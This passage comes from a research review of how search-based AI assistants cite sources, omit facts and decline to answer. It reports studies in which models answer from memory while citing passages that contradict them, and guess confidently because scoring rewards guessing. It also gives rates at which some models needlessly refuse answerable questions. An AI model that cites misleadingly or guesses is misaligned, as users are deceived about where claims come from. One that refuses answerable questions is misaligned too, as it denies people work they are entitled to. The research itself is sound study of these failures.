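3. They replace it throughout the passages, including the titles, with a false value. By default, they move a year by 18 to 40 years.
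4. They ask the same question again with the edited passages.
5. If the model gives the false value, they count the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, they count the claim as coming from memory. They discard answers with neither value and most answers with both.

When the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, one model still gave the correct year, 1037, from memory, but cited the passages anyway. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated that year and cited them, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was obviously wrong.

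Abbas and colleagues ran 800 questions on each of six open models. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share cited when from memory | Share cited when from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
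| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the citable claims came from the models' memory. The four larger models cited these claims about as readily as claims from the passages, so a citation did not help distinguish the two. The two smallest models often ignored the citation format.

The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. With a change of 2 to 5 years, the share of answers from memory fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. With a change of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the small changes probably give the fairer estimate of how often a model answers from memory when the page is plausible.

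In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's cases, the answer repeated the false value from the edited passage but also gave the true one and noted that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these claims as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

An earlier version of the test roughly doubled the rates because the researchers had edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the original year in a title and appear to have remembered it. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Three annotators then judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority verdict matched the labels 83% of the time.

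### Why support checkers miss these claims

Abbas and colleagues also tried to use an entailment model, the kind of checker that ALCE uses, to identify claims that came from a model's memory rather than the passages. They measured success by the AUC, which here is the chance that the checker ranks a claim from memory as less supported than a claim from the passages. The AUC ran from 0.45 to 0.55 across the six models, no better than guessing. Three other checkers did not do reliably better.

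The researchers attribute the chance-level scores to the nature of the problem, since a model that answers from memory tends to choose a page that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement will pass. That argument is sound for ordinary use, where the page and the model's memory usually match. But their experiment had removed the original value from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the claims from memory, and a good checker should have detected this. The scores therefore also show that these checkers are bad at spotting a wrong date, a serious weakness in a tool for measuring citation support.

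Removing a page to see whether the answer changes, much as Martinez suggests, also has limits. Abbas and colleagues deleted one passage at a time and measured how much less likely the claim became, which gave AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.67. A model can often get the same fact from another passage or from memory, so a small drop does not show that it didn't use the deleted passage.

The most successful methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. Their average AUC was 0.79, but at least 55% of the claims they flagged had actually come from the passages. The comparison mostly detects whether the model can give the fact without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value without any passages for 220 claims. It was more likely to answer from memory on these claims, but still followed the edited passages on 191 of them.

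All six models are far smaller than those behind the leading assistants. The rate rose with size within the Qwen family, but the differences among its three largest models are uncertain, and the trend can't be assumed to hold for a current commercial model without testing it. The test also requires a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of the answers to the main set of questions had one, but only 17% of the answers to questions that called for long explanations did. The results therefore provide little evidence about arguments, causes or opinions, which have no single value to swap.

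Using probabilities to detect when a model answers from memory requires access that is not available for the leading commercial models. Substituting passages requires only control over the passages, so outside researchers could do it with a commercial model by turning off its search and supplying edited pages.

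## Measuring citation coverage and omission

A check of citation support starts from the claims in an answer, so it cannot detect a fact or a source that the answer leaves out. Researchers look for such omissions by measuring "coverage", but they use the word for three different things:

- Claim coverage is the share of an answer's claims that carry a citation.
- Page coverage is the share of the visited pages that the answer credits.
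- Fact coverage is the share of the relevant facts that reach the answer.

Suppose an assistant visits ten pages about a new tram line and writes five sentences, each linked to the same council press release. Its claim coverage is 100% and its page coverage is 10%. If a complete answer needs eight facts and the press release omits four of them, including the cost overrun, fact coverage is 50%. The company behind the assistant could truthfully advertise the 100% figure. High claim coverage is also easier to achieve than high citation recall, because claim coverage counts a link even if the page doesn't support the claim.

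### Pages visited but not credited

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of page coverage. It defines the attribution gap as the number of relevant pages an assistant visited minus the number it cited. The study analysed 13,929 answers from Search Arena conversations in March and April 2025. The answers came from 11 models: four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, five of Perplexity's Sonar and two of Google's Gemini.

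The researchers counted a page as relevant if it appeared in the search log that the provider returned with the answer. They discarded citations with broken links or links to pages outside the log, so that these would not reduce the measured gap between relevant pages and cited pages. Search was available for every question, but 15.6% of the answers had no recorded page visit, and 30% contained no citation. In 61% of answers, the assistant visited at least one page that it did not cite.

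| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| No recorded visit | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| No citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Gemini's 92% may partly reflect how Google delivers citations. Strauss and colleagues counted references in the text of the answer, but by February 2026 Gemini's developer interface returned citations separately from that text. If it already did so in 2025, their count would have missed some citations. Yang also used Search Arena and found Google's models citing hundreds of news outlets.

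The raw medians also mix answers of different lengths on different topics. To compare the companies on equal terms, Strauss and colleagues used a regression in two parts. One part estimates the chance that an answer leaves any visited page uncited. The other looks only at answers that did so and estimates how many pages they left out. Multiplying the two results gives the expected gap:

expected gap = P(gap above 0) × average gap when it is above 0

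For a typical question about current affairs, with five search results and an answer of about 2,100 characters, Sonar had an estimated 99.3% chance of leaving at least one page uncited and an expected gap of 3.12 pages. Gemini had a 70.3% chance and an expected gap of 3.04, while GPT-4o had a 10.5% chance and an expected gap of 0.18. When Gemini left out any pages, it left out about 4.3 on average (the expected gap divided by the chance), compared with 3.1 for Sonar. However, Sonar usually visited ten pages rather than the five assumed here, so its gap in practice was larger.

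When an answer had a gap, meaning it left some visited pages uncited, each additional page visited raised the expected number of uncited pages by about 13%, while doubling the answer's length lowered it by about 11%. Gaps were 76% larger for shopping questions than for other topics, even though a link to a product review or price comparison can earn its publisher money directly.

Because two models had answered every question, the researchers could also compare how many extra citations a model gave for each extra page it visited. The figure ranged from 0.19 to 0.45 and varied much more between versions from the same company than between companies. Perplexity's reasoning versions scored more than twice as high as its weakest version. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the gap results from design choices rather than technical limits. This seems right for the number of links, but they did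 not test whether the extra citations were accurate.

### Why a trimmed log hides the gap

Strauss and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's tiny gap mainly to incomplete logs rather than exemplary behaviour. OpenAI seemed to disclose few pages beyond those the model cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from its log, and in limited tests OpenAI's consumer interface showed far more visits than its developer interface.

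Two assistants could each visit ten pages and cite two, yet have different attribution gaps. If one provider publishes the full log, its gap is eight. If the other lists only the two cited pages, its gap is zero, and a ranking by attribution gap would put it first. An assistant that never searches would also have a gap of zero. About a third of Gemini's answers had no gap because Gemini did not search.

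Later figures from OpenAI's developer interface are much higher. In Chen and Koudas's 2026 test, GPT-5.4 nano left an average of 23 consulted pages uncited. The model and the questions had changed, but at least part of the increase probably comes from fuller records. A full log can also exaggerate the gap between pages consulted and pages cited if it lists pages that contributed nothing to the answer.

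Strauss and colleagues propose that providers attach a permanent identifier and the search system's relevance score to every retrieved page, and keep both in the record that accompanies the answer. Outsiders could then check whether an assistant had ignored highly relevant pages. The proposal works only if the provider records every page, and providers that would look worse with complete logs have little reason to volunteer them.

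### Journalism used without credit

The attribution gap also leaves out material a model learned from during training, because there is no page visit to count. Bridgman and Owen examined such material in another part of their audit of Canadian news. In February 2026, they turned search off and asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 2,267 news stories published since January 2024.

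For stories that predated a model's training cutoff, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge of the event. Of those responses, 92% gave no source, not even a vague reference to "Canadian media". Accuracy dropped sharply for stories after the cutoff, which is good evidence that the knowledge came from training. The audit could not establish which texts the knowledge came from, since news agencies and Wikipedia often cover the same events. A model generally has no record of where it learned a fact, so a source it named from memory might be a guess.

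In the part of the audit that used search, Bridgman and Owen also asked about the topics of the 140 articles without naming the outlet or requesting citations. A language model judged whether each answer contained any of the corresponding article's distinctive reporting, such as particular people, sums of money or findings.

| Model | Answers with distinctive reporting | Answers linking to a Canadian news site |
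|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 66% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 29% |

Overall, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Depending on the model, only 1% to 16% named the outlet that had published the article. GPT-5 mini included a link in more than 90% of its responses, but many of the links led to sites such as Wikipedia, Reuters or American outlets. An answer can therefore include many citations without crediting the newsroom that did the reporting.

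The answers usually had limited overlap with the original articles. About 57% of answers covered part of the distinctive reporting in other words, 8% paraphrased the article closely, and fewer than 2% reproduced it word for word. Because models often find the same story at another outlet, an answer that doesn't name the original outlet does not prove that the model used its article without credit.

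When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the share of answers that named it ranged from 74% (Grok) to 97% (Claude). Bridgman and Owen take this as evidence that companies could have their assistants credit outlets by default. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the model could repeat the name from the question.

### Facts that reach the answer

To measure fact coverage, researchers need a list of the separate facts, or nuggets, that a complete answer should contain. The score is then

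nugget recall = nuggets stated in the answer ÷ nuggets on the list

Researchers can also measure coverage in the retrieved pages, before the model writes anything. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) combined 334 topics from seven existing datasets and measured the share of each topic's nuggets, or separate pieces of relevant information, that appeared in the first 20 documents a search system returned. Topics averaged 6 to 30 nuggets, depending on the dataset.

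Developers traditionally judge search results by relevance, scoring each document on its own, so ten documents that repeat the same fact can all score highly. Samuel and colleagues had a second model reorder the search results for a set of report topics, with Chinese, Persian and Russian news as sources. The relevance score rose only from 0.819 to 0.821, but the share of nuggets in the top 20 documents fell from 0.836 to 0.786, apparently because the new order favoured documents about the same aspects of the topic.

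Across the seven datasets, the best of six search systems retrieved about 70% of the nuggets on average. This limits what the assistant can write from its sources, although it may supply some missing facts from what it learned in training. A language model produced many of the labels showing which documents contain which nuggets, so small differences between systems may not be reliable.

### Testing a summary by editing its source

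Even with a list of nuggets, it can be hard to decide whether a loosely worded answer contains a particular one. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) addresses this by changing one fact in the source, leaving the summary untouched, and measuring how much less likely the summary becomes according to a language model.

In one of their examples, a meeting transcript reports that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. One summary repeats the figure, and another refers only to "a large share" of schools. The researchers replace the figure in the transcript with two thirds, one half and one third in turn. The exact summary now contradicts its source, so its probability should drop. The vague summary still fits fairly well, so its probability should change less. The score is

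dependence = average over the edits of [L(summary | original source) − L(summary | edited source)]

where L is the average log probability of the summary's tokens. With invented numbers, if the edits lower L from −2.00 to −2.10 for the exact summary, its dependence is 0.10. If they lower L from −2.20 to −2.21 for the vague one, its dependence is 0.01, which suggests that the vague summary omits the fact.

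Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries that differed only in whether they contained the chosen fact. With four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the AUC for recognising the summary without the fact was between 0.76 and 0.83. The best method they tried that did not edit the source reached 0.64. When they deleted an unrelated passage instead, the results were close to chance, so the signal depended on the chosen fact.

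Much of the measured effect also depended on wording. When the researchers subtracted the change in probabilities caused by harmless rephrasing of the source, the AUC with one edit per fact fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source reversed the result. A summary that borrows the source's vocabulary may therefore score better than one that states the same fact in its own words.

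The scoring model can differ from the model that wrote the summary, so an open model could check a commercial assistant's answer. For the same reason, a high score does not establish that the model that wrote the summary took the fact from the source.

### Where the facts are lost

A low nugget recall does not show which part of the system lost the facts. For example, a complete answer to an invented question about why a town closed its bridge might need 12 nuggets. The search engine could find pages containing 10 of them, but the pages it returns contain only 8. The answer states 6 and cites a source for 5 of those.

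| Step | Nuggets remaining | Share kept | Possible reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findable | 10 of 12 | 83% | The page is not in the search index |
| Retrieved | 8 of 10 | 80% | The queries were too narrow |
| Stated | 6 of 8 | 75% | The model passed over the fact |
| Cited | 5 of 6 | 83% | The model left out the link |

Multiplying the shares gives the overall result:

10/12 × 8/10 × 6/8 × 5/6 = 5/12

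About 42% of the nuggets appear in the answer with a citation. Claim coverage for the same answer is 83%, and nugget recall is 50%. If the model had stated all 8 retrieved nuggets and cited them at the same rate, the overall result would have risen to 56%. A larger search index would not have added the two retrieved nuggets that the model left out of the answer.

The multiplication works only if the nuggets at each step are a subset of those at the previous step. If the model states a fact from memory and no retrieved page contains it, researchers have to count that fact separately.

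Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, published a breakdown of this kind for AI agents that search computer records, reconstruct a series of events and write a report with citations. For each event, the researchers specified which combinations of records would be sufficient evidence. They then looked for a sufficient combination in the available records, in the agent's search results and in the report's citations:

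cited ÷ all events = (supportable ÷ all events) × (found ÷ supportable) × (cited ÷ found)

On average, the 11 models found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the supportable events and cited it for 25.0%. Three of the stronger models show how the losses can differ:

| Model | Found, as a share of supportable | Cited, as a share of found | Cited, as a share of supportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 63.8% | 48.2% |
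| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 60.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 71.4% | 41.4% |

The available records supported 81.8% of all events, so GPT-6 Astra's reports cited sufficient evidence for about 39% of them (0.818 × 0.755 × 0.638). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had nearly equal overall results, but GPT-5.6 Sol found more evidence and cited a smaller share of it. Because Wang and colleagues examined only citations, their last factor combines two steps of the bridge example, stating a fact and citing it.

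Similar totals can also hide different omissions. In one comparison, the researchers removed some types of record and considered only events that the remaining records could support. The share of these events with sufficient citations fell slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%. However, 35.5% of the events that had sufficient citations before the removal no longer had them afterward, while other events gained them. In 72.7% of these losses, the model did not find sufficient evidence after the removal, and in the other 27.3% it found the evidence but did not cite it.

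A report can lose facts after the model has written them. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafted a 922-word report on legal compliance for AI used in hiring. A review step then asked the model to add a citation to the opening sentence and keep the rest. The model returned only the corrected 21-word sentence, and the software accepted it as the whole report, which had a nugget recall of zero.

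### Who decides which facts matter

Any measure of fact coverage depends on which facts are chosen, and Karkehabadi and colleagues leave that choice to whoever uses their method. Much of the practical experience in choosing facts comes from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models broke each research request into subtopics and people reviewed the results. A request about the influence of sport on society, for example, produced subtopics on athletes' pay, inclusion and how equipment affects a sport's popularity. The models labelled a subtopic "vital" if a good answer had to include it and "okay" if it was worthwhile but not essential. Answers were limited to 400 words, so a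 system had to leave some material out.

The process in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) relies more on human judgement. Assessors consider who is asking, identify the questions that a good report for that person would answer, and write nuggets from facts in the documents. A patient and a surgeon asking about the same operation could therefore need different nuggets, and an answer that was complete for one would have omissions for the other.

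Zendel and colleagues report that the choice of list can change scores substantially. For 25 topics in the 2026 track, the organisers scored the submitted reports against one list of nuggets written by people and another generated automatically. The median score for vital nuggets was 0.488 with the human list and 0.155 with the automatic one. The same language model graded the reports both times, so the list alone accounts for this two-thirds drop. The highest score fell much less, from 0.729 to 0.666.

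People did not always prefer the higher-scoring report. On 17 other topics, assessors compared reports from two of the team's systems. The system built on GPT-5.6 Sol covered 89% of the nuggets and the one built on the open-weight model GLM-5 covered 82%, but the assessors favoured the GLM-5 system on 13 of the topics. On a school safety topic, the GLM-5 report covered only a third of the nuggets but won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the GPT-5.6 Sol report covered 83% and won 6 of 14.

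GLM-5's reports were shorter on most topics and easier to read on all 17, but the researchers could not show that this explained the preference. On the 25 topics with two lists, the assessors leaned towards GPT-5.6 Sol, though the difference could have been due to chance. They had written nuggets for those topics before comparing the reports, which may have made them more alert to missing facts.

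Nugget recall also does not penalize length. Longer reports tended to score higher, and the correlation between length and score was 0.72 with the automatic list. Developers can also build systems around the measure. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one that generates its own nuggets, keeps the top 20 and selects sentences to cover each. This is a sensible way to avoid gaps, but it helps readers only if the system's nuggets are close to what they want to know.

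### When leaving out a page is good judgement

Strauss and colleagues treat every page in the log as relevant. They call the attribution gap "ecosystem exploitation" because publishers depend on credit and visits to pay for their work. Readers, however, may lose nothing when a page goes uncited.

Suppose an assistant visits ten pages about a court case. Four carry the same news agency report, two concern a different person with the same name, and one predates the verdict. The assistant cites one copy of the agency report and the three remaining pages. The gap between pages visited and pages cited is six, but the reader has missed nothing. The agency may still object if the cited copy is a reprint on another company's website. If the assistant also visits an eleventh page, the only one to mention that an appeal court overturned the verdict, and leaves it out, the gap rises only to seven but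 the answer becomes seriously misleading.

An assistant could close the gap by citing every page it retrieved, but readers would then have more links to check. It would probably also send them to more disinformation sites, judging by GPT-5's long source lists in the audit by Vykopal and colleagues.

A better test is to check whether an uncited page contains a vital nugget missing from the answer. If it does, the model may have selected poorly or a rule may have excluded the source, and the size of the attribution gap does not show which.

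## Declining because the evidence is insufficient

When none of the pages an assistant retrieved contains the fact needed to answer a question, the right reply may be to decline for lack of evidence (an evidential abstention). To do this well, the model must detect that the pages do not settle the question and tell the user what is missing.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested this with the video game Minecraft. They gave models pages from the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025, and asked about features that the wiki documented only later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the retrieved pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Three models gave very different replies:

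- Gemma 4 31B replied that the pages did not contain the answer and listed the four kinds of armor they did cover.
- Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item in the game, so it would provide 0 points.
- Llama 3.3 70B, working without the pages, answered 8.

Only Gemma's reply is a good abstention. Qwen's reply, though it looks careful, treats an item as nonexistent because old pages don't mention it, an error Thakur and colleagues call premise denial. A player who owns the armor would spot the mistake, but another AI system relying on the reply might not.

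### How evidence falls short

The table gives an example of each of five common problems. The example for "outdated" is copper horse armor. The example for "ambiguous" comes from *Sufficient Context* by Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), and the other three come from *RefusalBench* by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025).

| Problem | Example | What a good reply tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The pages never name the company's chief executive | The name is not in the pages |
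| Conflicting | Revenue is $10 million in one place and $12 million in another | Both figures, and where each comes from |
| Outdated | The wiki pages predate copper horse armor | The date of the pages, and that the item may be newer |
| Ambiguous | Asked which country Ali lives in, the assistant finds only "Ali lives in Paris" | It could be Paris in France or Paris in Texas |
| False premise | The user asks about a company's Mars division, and the pages show that it has none | The division does not exist |

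The false premise differs from the copper armor case because the pages contradict the question instead of merely failing to mention its subject.

Sometimes only the user can supply the missing fact, and the most helpful reply is to ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) describes an assistant that finds the correct rule on redundancy pay, which requires two years' service, but tells a user with fourteen months' service that they qualify.

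Some questions can be answered only in part. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on questions where they should answer some parts and decline others. Wen and colleagues count this mixed response as abstention in their framework.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Evidence that falls short of proof can still make one answer likely, so an assistant needs a rule for how much doubt is too much. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring system built around a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then

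expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The two pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print this penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Two levels of confidence on either side of the threshold lead to opposite decisions:

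| Confidence | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 | Abstain |

Most tests of language models score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who trains a model to maximise such a score, or picks the version that scores highest, will tend to end up with one that guesses. Search does not remove this incentive, because the model must still either guess or abstain when a search fails.

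Search-R1, a search model whose training rewarded exact matches with the right answer, fits this account. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took the passages that answered a question out of a Wikipedia index and let the model search the rest. It never declined, and it gave wrong answers 94% to 97% of the time. That result alone does not show that the reward caused this. Kirichenko and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested the Tülu 3 models after each stage of training and found that the models got worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

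The threshold rule also needs confidence estimates that match the model's accuracy. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, the models gave the maximum level for more than 73% of responses, but only 40% to 69% were right. A threshold of 0.75 would have stopped few of the errors.

### Missed and needless abstentions

A missed abstention is an answer to a question that the evidence does not settle. A needless abstention is a refusal to answer a question that it does settle. Each has its own rate:

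missed abstention rate = unanswerable questions answered ÷ all unanswerable questions

needless abstention rate = answerable questions declined ÷ all answerable questions

An assistant that declines every question answers 0% of the questions it should decline but also declines 100% of the questions it should answer, so neither rate means much alone. The search tools in the Tow Center's 2025 test seldom declined, which limits needless abstentions but allows more wrong answers.

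Muhamed and colleagues designed RefusalBench to measure how often models decline questions they could answer and how often they answer questions they should decline. They started with 100 questions based on a single passage and 100 based on several documents, all of which leading models could answer. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, edited the questions or texts using 176 techniques, which covered six kinds of defect at three strengths. These four were also among the models tested. The mildest edits left the question answerable, and the stronger ones made it unanswerable. An edit entered the benchmark only if every model checking it approved. This produced 1,600 single-passage and 1,506 multi-document items. An expert checked 180 of each and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the multi-document items.

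The models had to either answer the question or give a code for the specific defect that prevented an answer. Of more than 30 models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with one passage, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy was 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason, so these scores understate how often models detected a problem. Models often labeled other defects "missing information", which can mislead users, because someone who is told that a figure is missing has no reason to suspect that two pages disagree about it.

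GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have declined, but it declined more than 60% of the answerable ones. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer errors of one kind usually made more of the other. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4, which correctly declined every task with contradictory evidence but also declined 25.9% of answerable questions. GPT-5 declined 6.5% of answerable questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 4.6%.

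### Whether retrieved pages encourage guessing

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. People labelled 115 questions with their accompanying texts by this standard, and 52 of the texts were insufficient. The researchers then compared how models behaved with each kind of text:

| Model | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong |
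|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 40.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 15.4% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 36.5% | 11.1% | 3.2% |

The remaining answers were correct, including some given with insufficient text. On larger sets of questions, labelled by Gemini 1.5 Pro (whose labels had matched human ones 93% of the time), leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient text. Some of these answers came from parametric memory, some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the text filled a gap in the model's memory. An assistant that declined whenever the text was insufficient would give none of these correct answers. Whether an answer from memory counts as a missed abstention depends on what users have been promised. If they have been promised answers drawn only from the product's documents, it counts as one even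 when it is correct.

Models declined less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any accompanying text may raise a model's confidence. But part of the drop is desirable, because the documents answered many of the questions.

Thakur and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring abstention only on their 300 unanswerable questions. They tested 27 models, some with extended reasoning both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. One round of retrieval significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of them. Letting the model request up to two more rounds lowered the rate again in 30, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. A first set of pages without the answer seems to help the model detect that the evidence is missing, but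 further pages on related subjects seem to make it more likely to answer.

*CLADE* (2026) also found that a page that comes close to the answer can make a model less likely to decline. Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.8% of the time when the page did not address the question, but 55.3% when the page gave only the general category of the answer. Across the models of similar size, 84% to 95% of answers were right when the page named the answer, compared with 46% to 59% when it gave only the category.

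### When the page is wrong

A page can also state a false answer clearly. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models the same questions with different sets of five passages. Some sets supported the right answer, some had no answer, and some contained one passage edited to support a wrong answer. One edited passage replaced the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer and still read naturally.

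When told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions whose answer was missing. With the misleading passage present, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name or value. Setiawan compared this instruction with four alternatives:

| Method | Misleading questions answered | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 0.2% |
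| Instruction to abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 0% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning first | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from the model's memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly under the simple instruction when it had good passages, so the simple instruction scores 0% by definition. But it also reduced the share of questions answered with good passages from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been right.

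In both memory checks, the model answers the question again without any passages. If its confidence in that second answer is at least 50%, the first check compares the two answers, and the second uses another model to look for a passage that contradicts the answer from memory. Both checks fail if the main model has no useful knowledge of the subject or gives the same wrong answer both times.

Setiawan sets a demanding standard by counting every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. The other four passages did not contain the right answer, and without any passages the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly. A careful person with only those passages would often have answered too. The context was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition because it supported a plausible answer, and telling a model to check for sufficient information cannot help it detect a well-written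 falsehood. An assistant with live search can look for a second source, which these models could not do.

### Larger, newer and reasoning models

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions, including questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details, unclear intentions, subjective answers and answers that changed after a model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on them, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Making a model larger had almost no effect on abstention, even between versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

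Training for step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average in the two models that the researchers could compare with their original versions. The reasoning often included doubt that the final answer left out, and the models sometimes made up details missing from the question. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) describing when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without significantly reducing the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

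These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern has partly persisted. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between correct abstention and a model's size or release date. Without retrieval, extended reasoning lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models where it could be switched on and off, mostly because the models denied the question's premise instead of abstaining. With retrieval, the effect varied between models. The findings on reasoning and release date depend on counting premise denials, such as Qwen's reply about copper armor, as errors rather than abstentions.

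The clearest results for recent commercial models with search come from Chandradevan and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 557 questions. With the answering passages removed, the search tool still returned its five best matches, as an ordinary search engine would. The two models declined in only 0.4% to 2.3% of cases. An instruction to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence raised this to 17.3% on average. The effect on the 257 questions from Natural Questions was as follows:

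| Model | Instruction | Declined | Right from memory | Wrong or hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | No | 0.4% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | 21.4% | 22.2% | 50.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | 0.8% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 11.3% | 31.1% | 30.0% |

The other runs ended with no answer. For Opus 5.5, nearly all of the additional abstentions replaced right answers from memory, and the number of wrong answers hardly fell. For Sonnet 5.5, they replaced about as many right answers as wrong ones. Neither model became less accurate on questions whose answers were in the index. The scoring matched answers against a list of accepted wordings, so it probably overstates the number of wrong answers.

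Chandradevan and colleagues also changed the search tool so that it reported failure instead of returning irrelevant passages. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, this raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory despite the message. The experiment assumed a tool that always detected its own failures, which no real tool does. A language model screening the passages for Qwen3-8B reported failure on 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 28% to 36% of the answerable ones.

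The wording of a conversation can affect whether a model abstains as much as the evidence does. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a claim raised the abstention rate of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss by 41.3 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. An earlier confident statement by the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the rise may be due to that request rather than social pressure.

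### Training models to abstain

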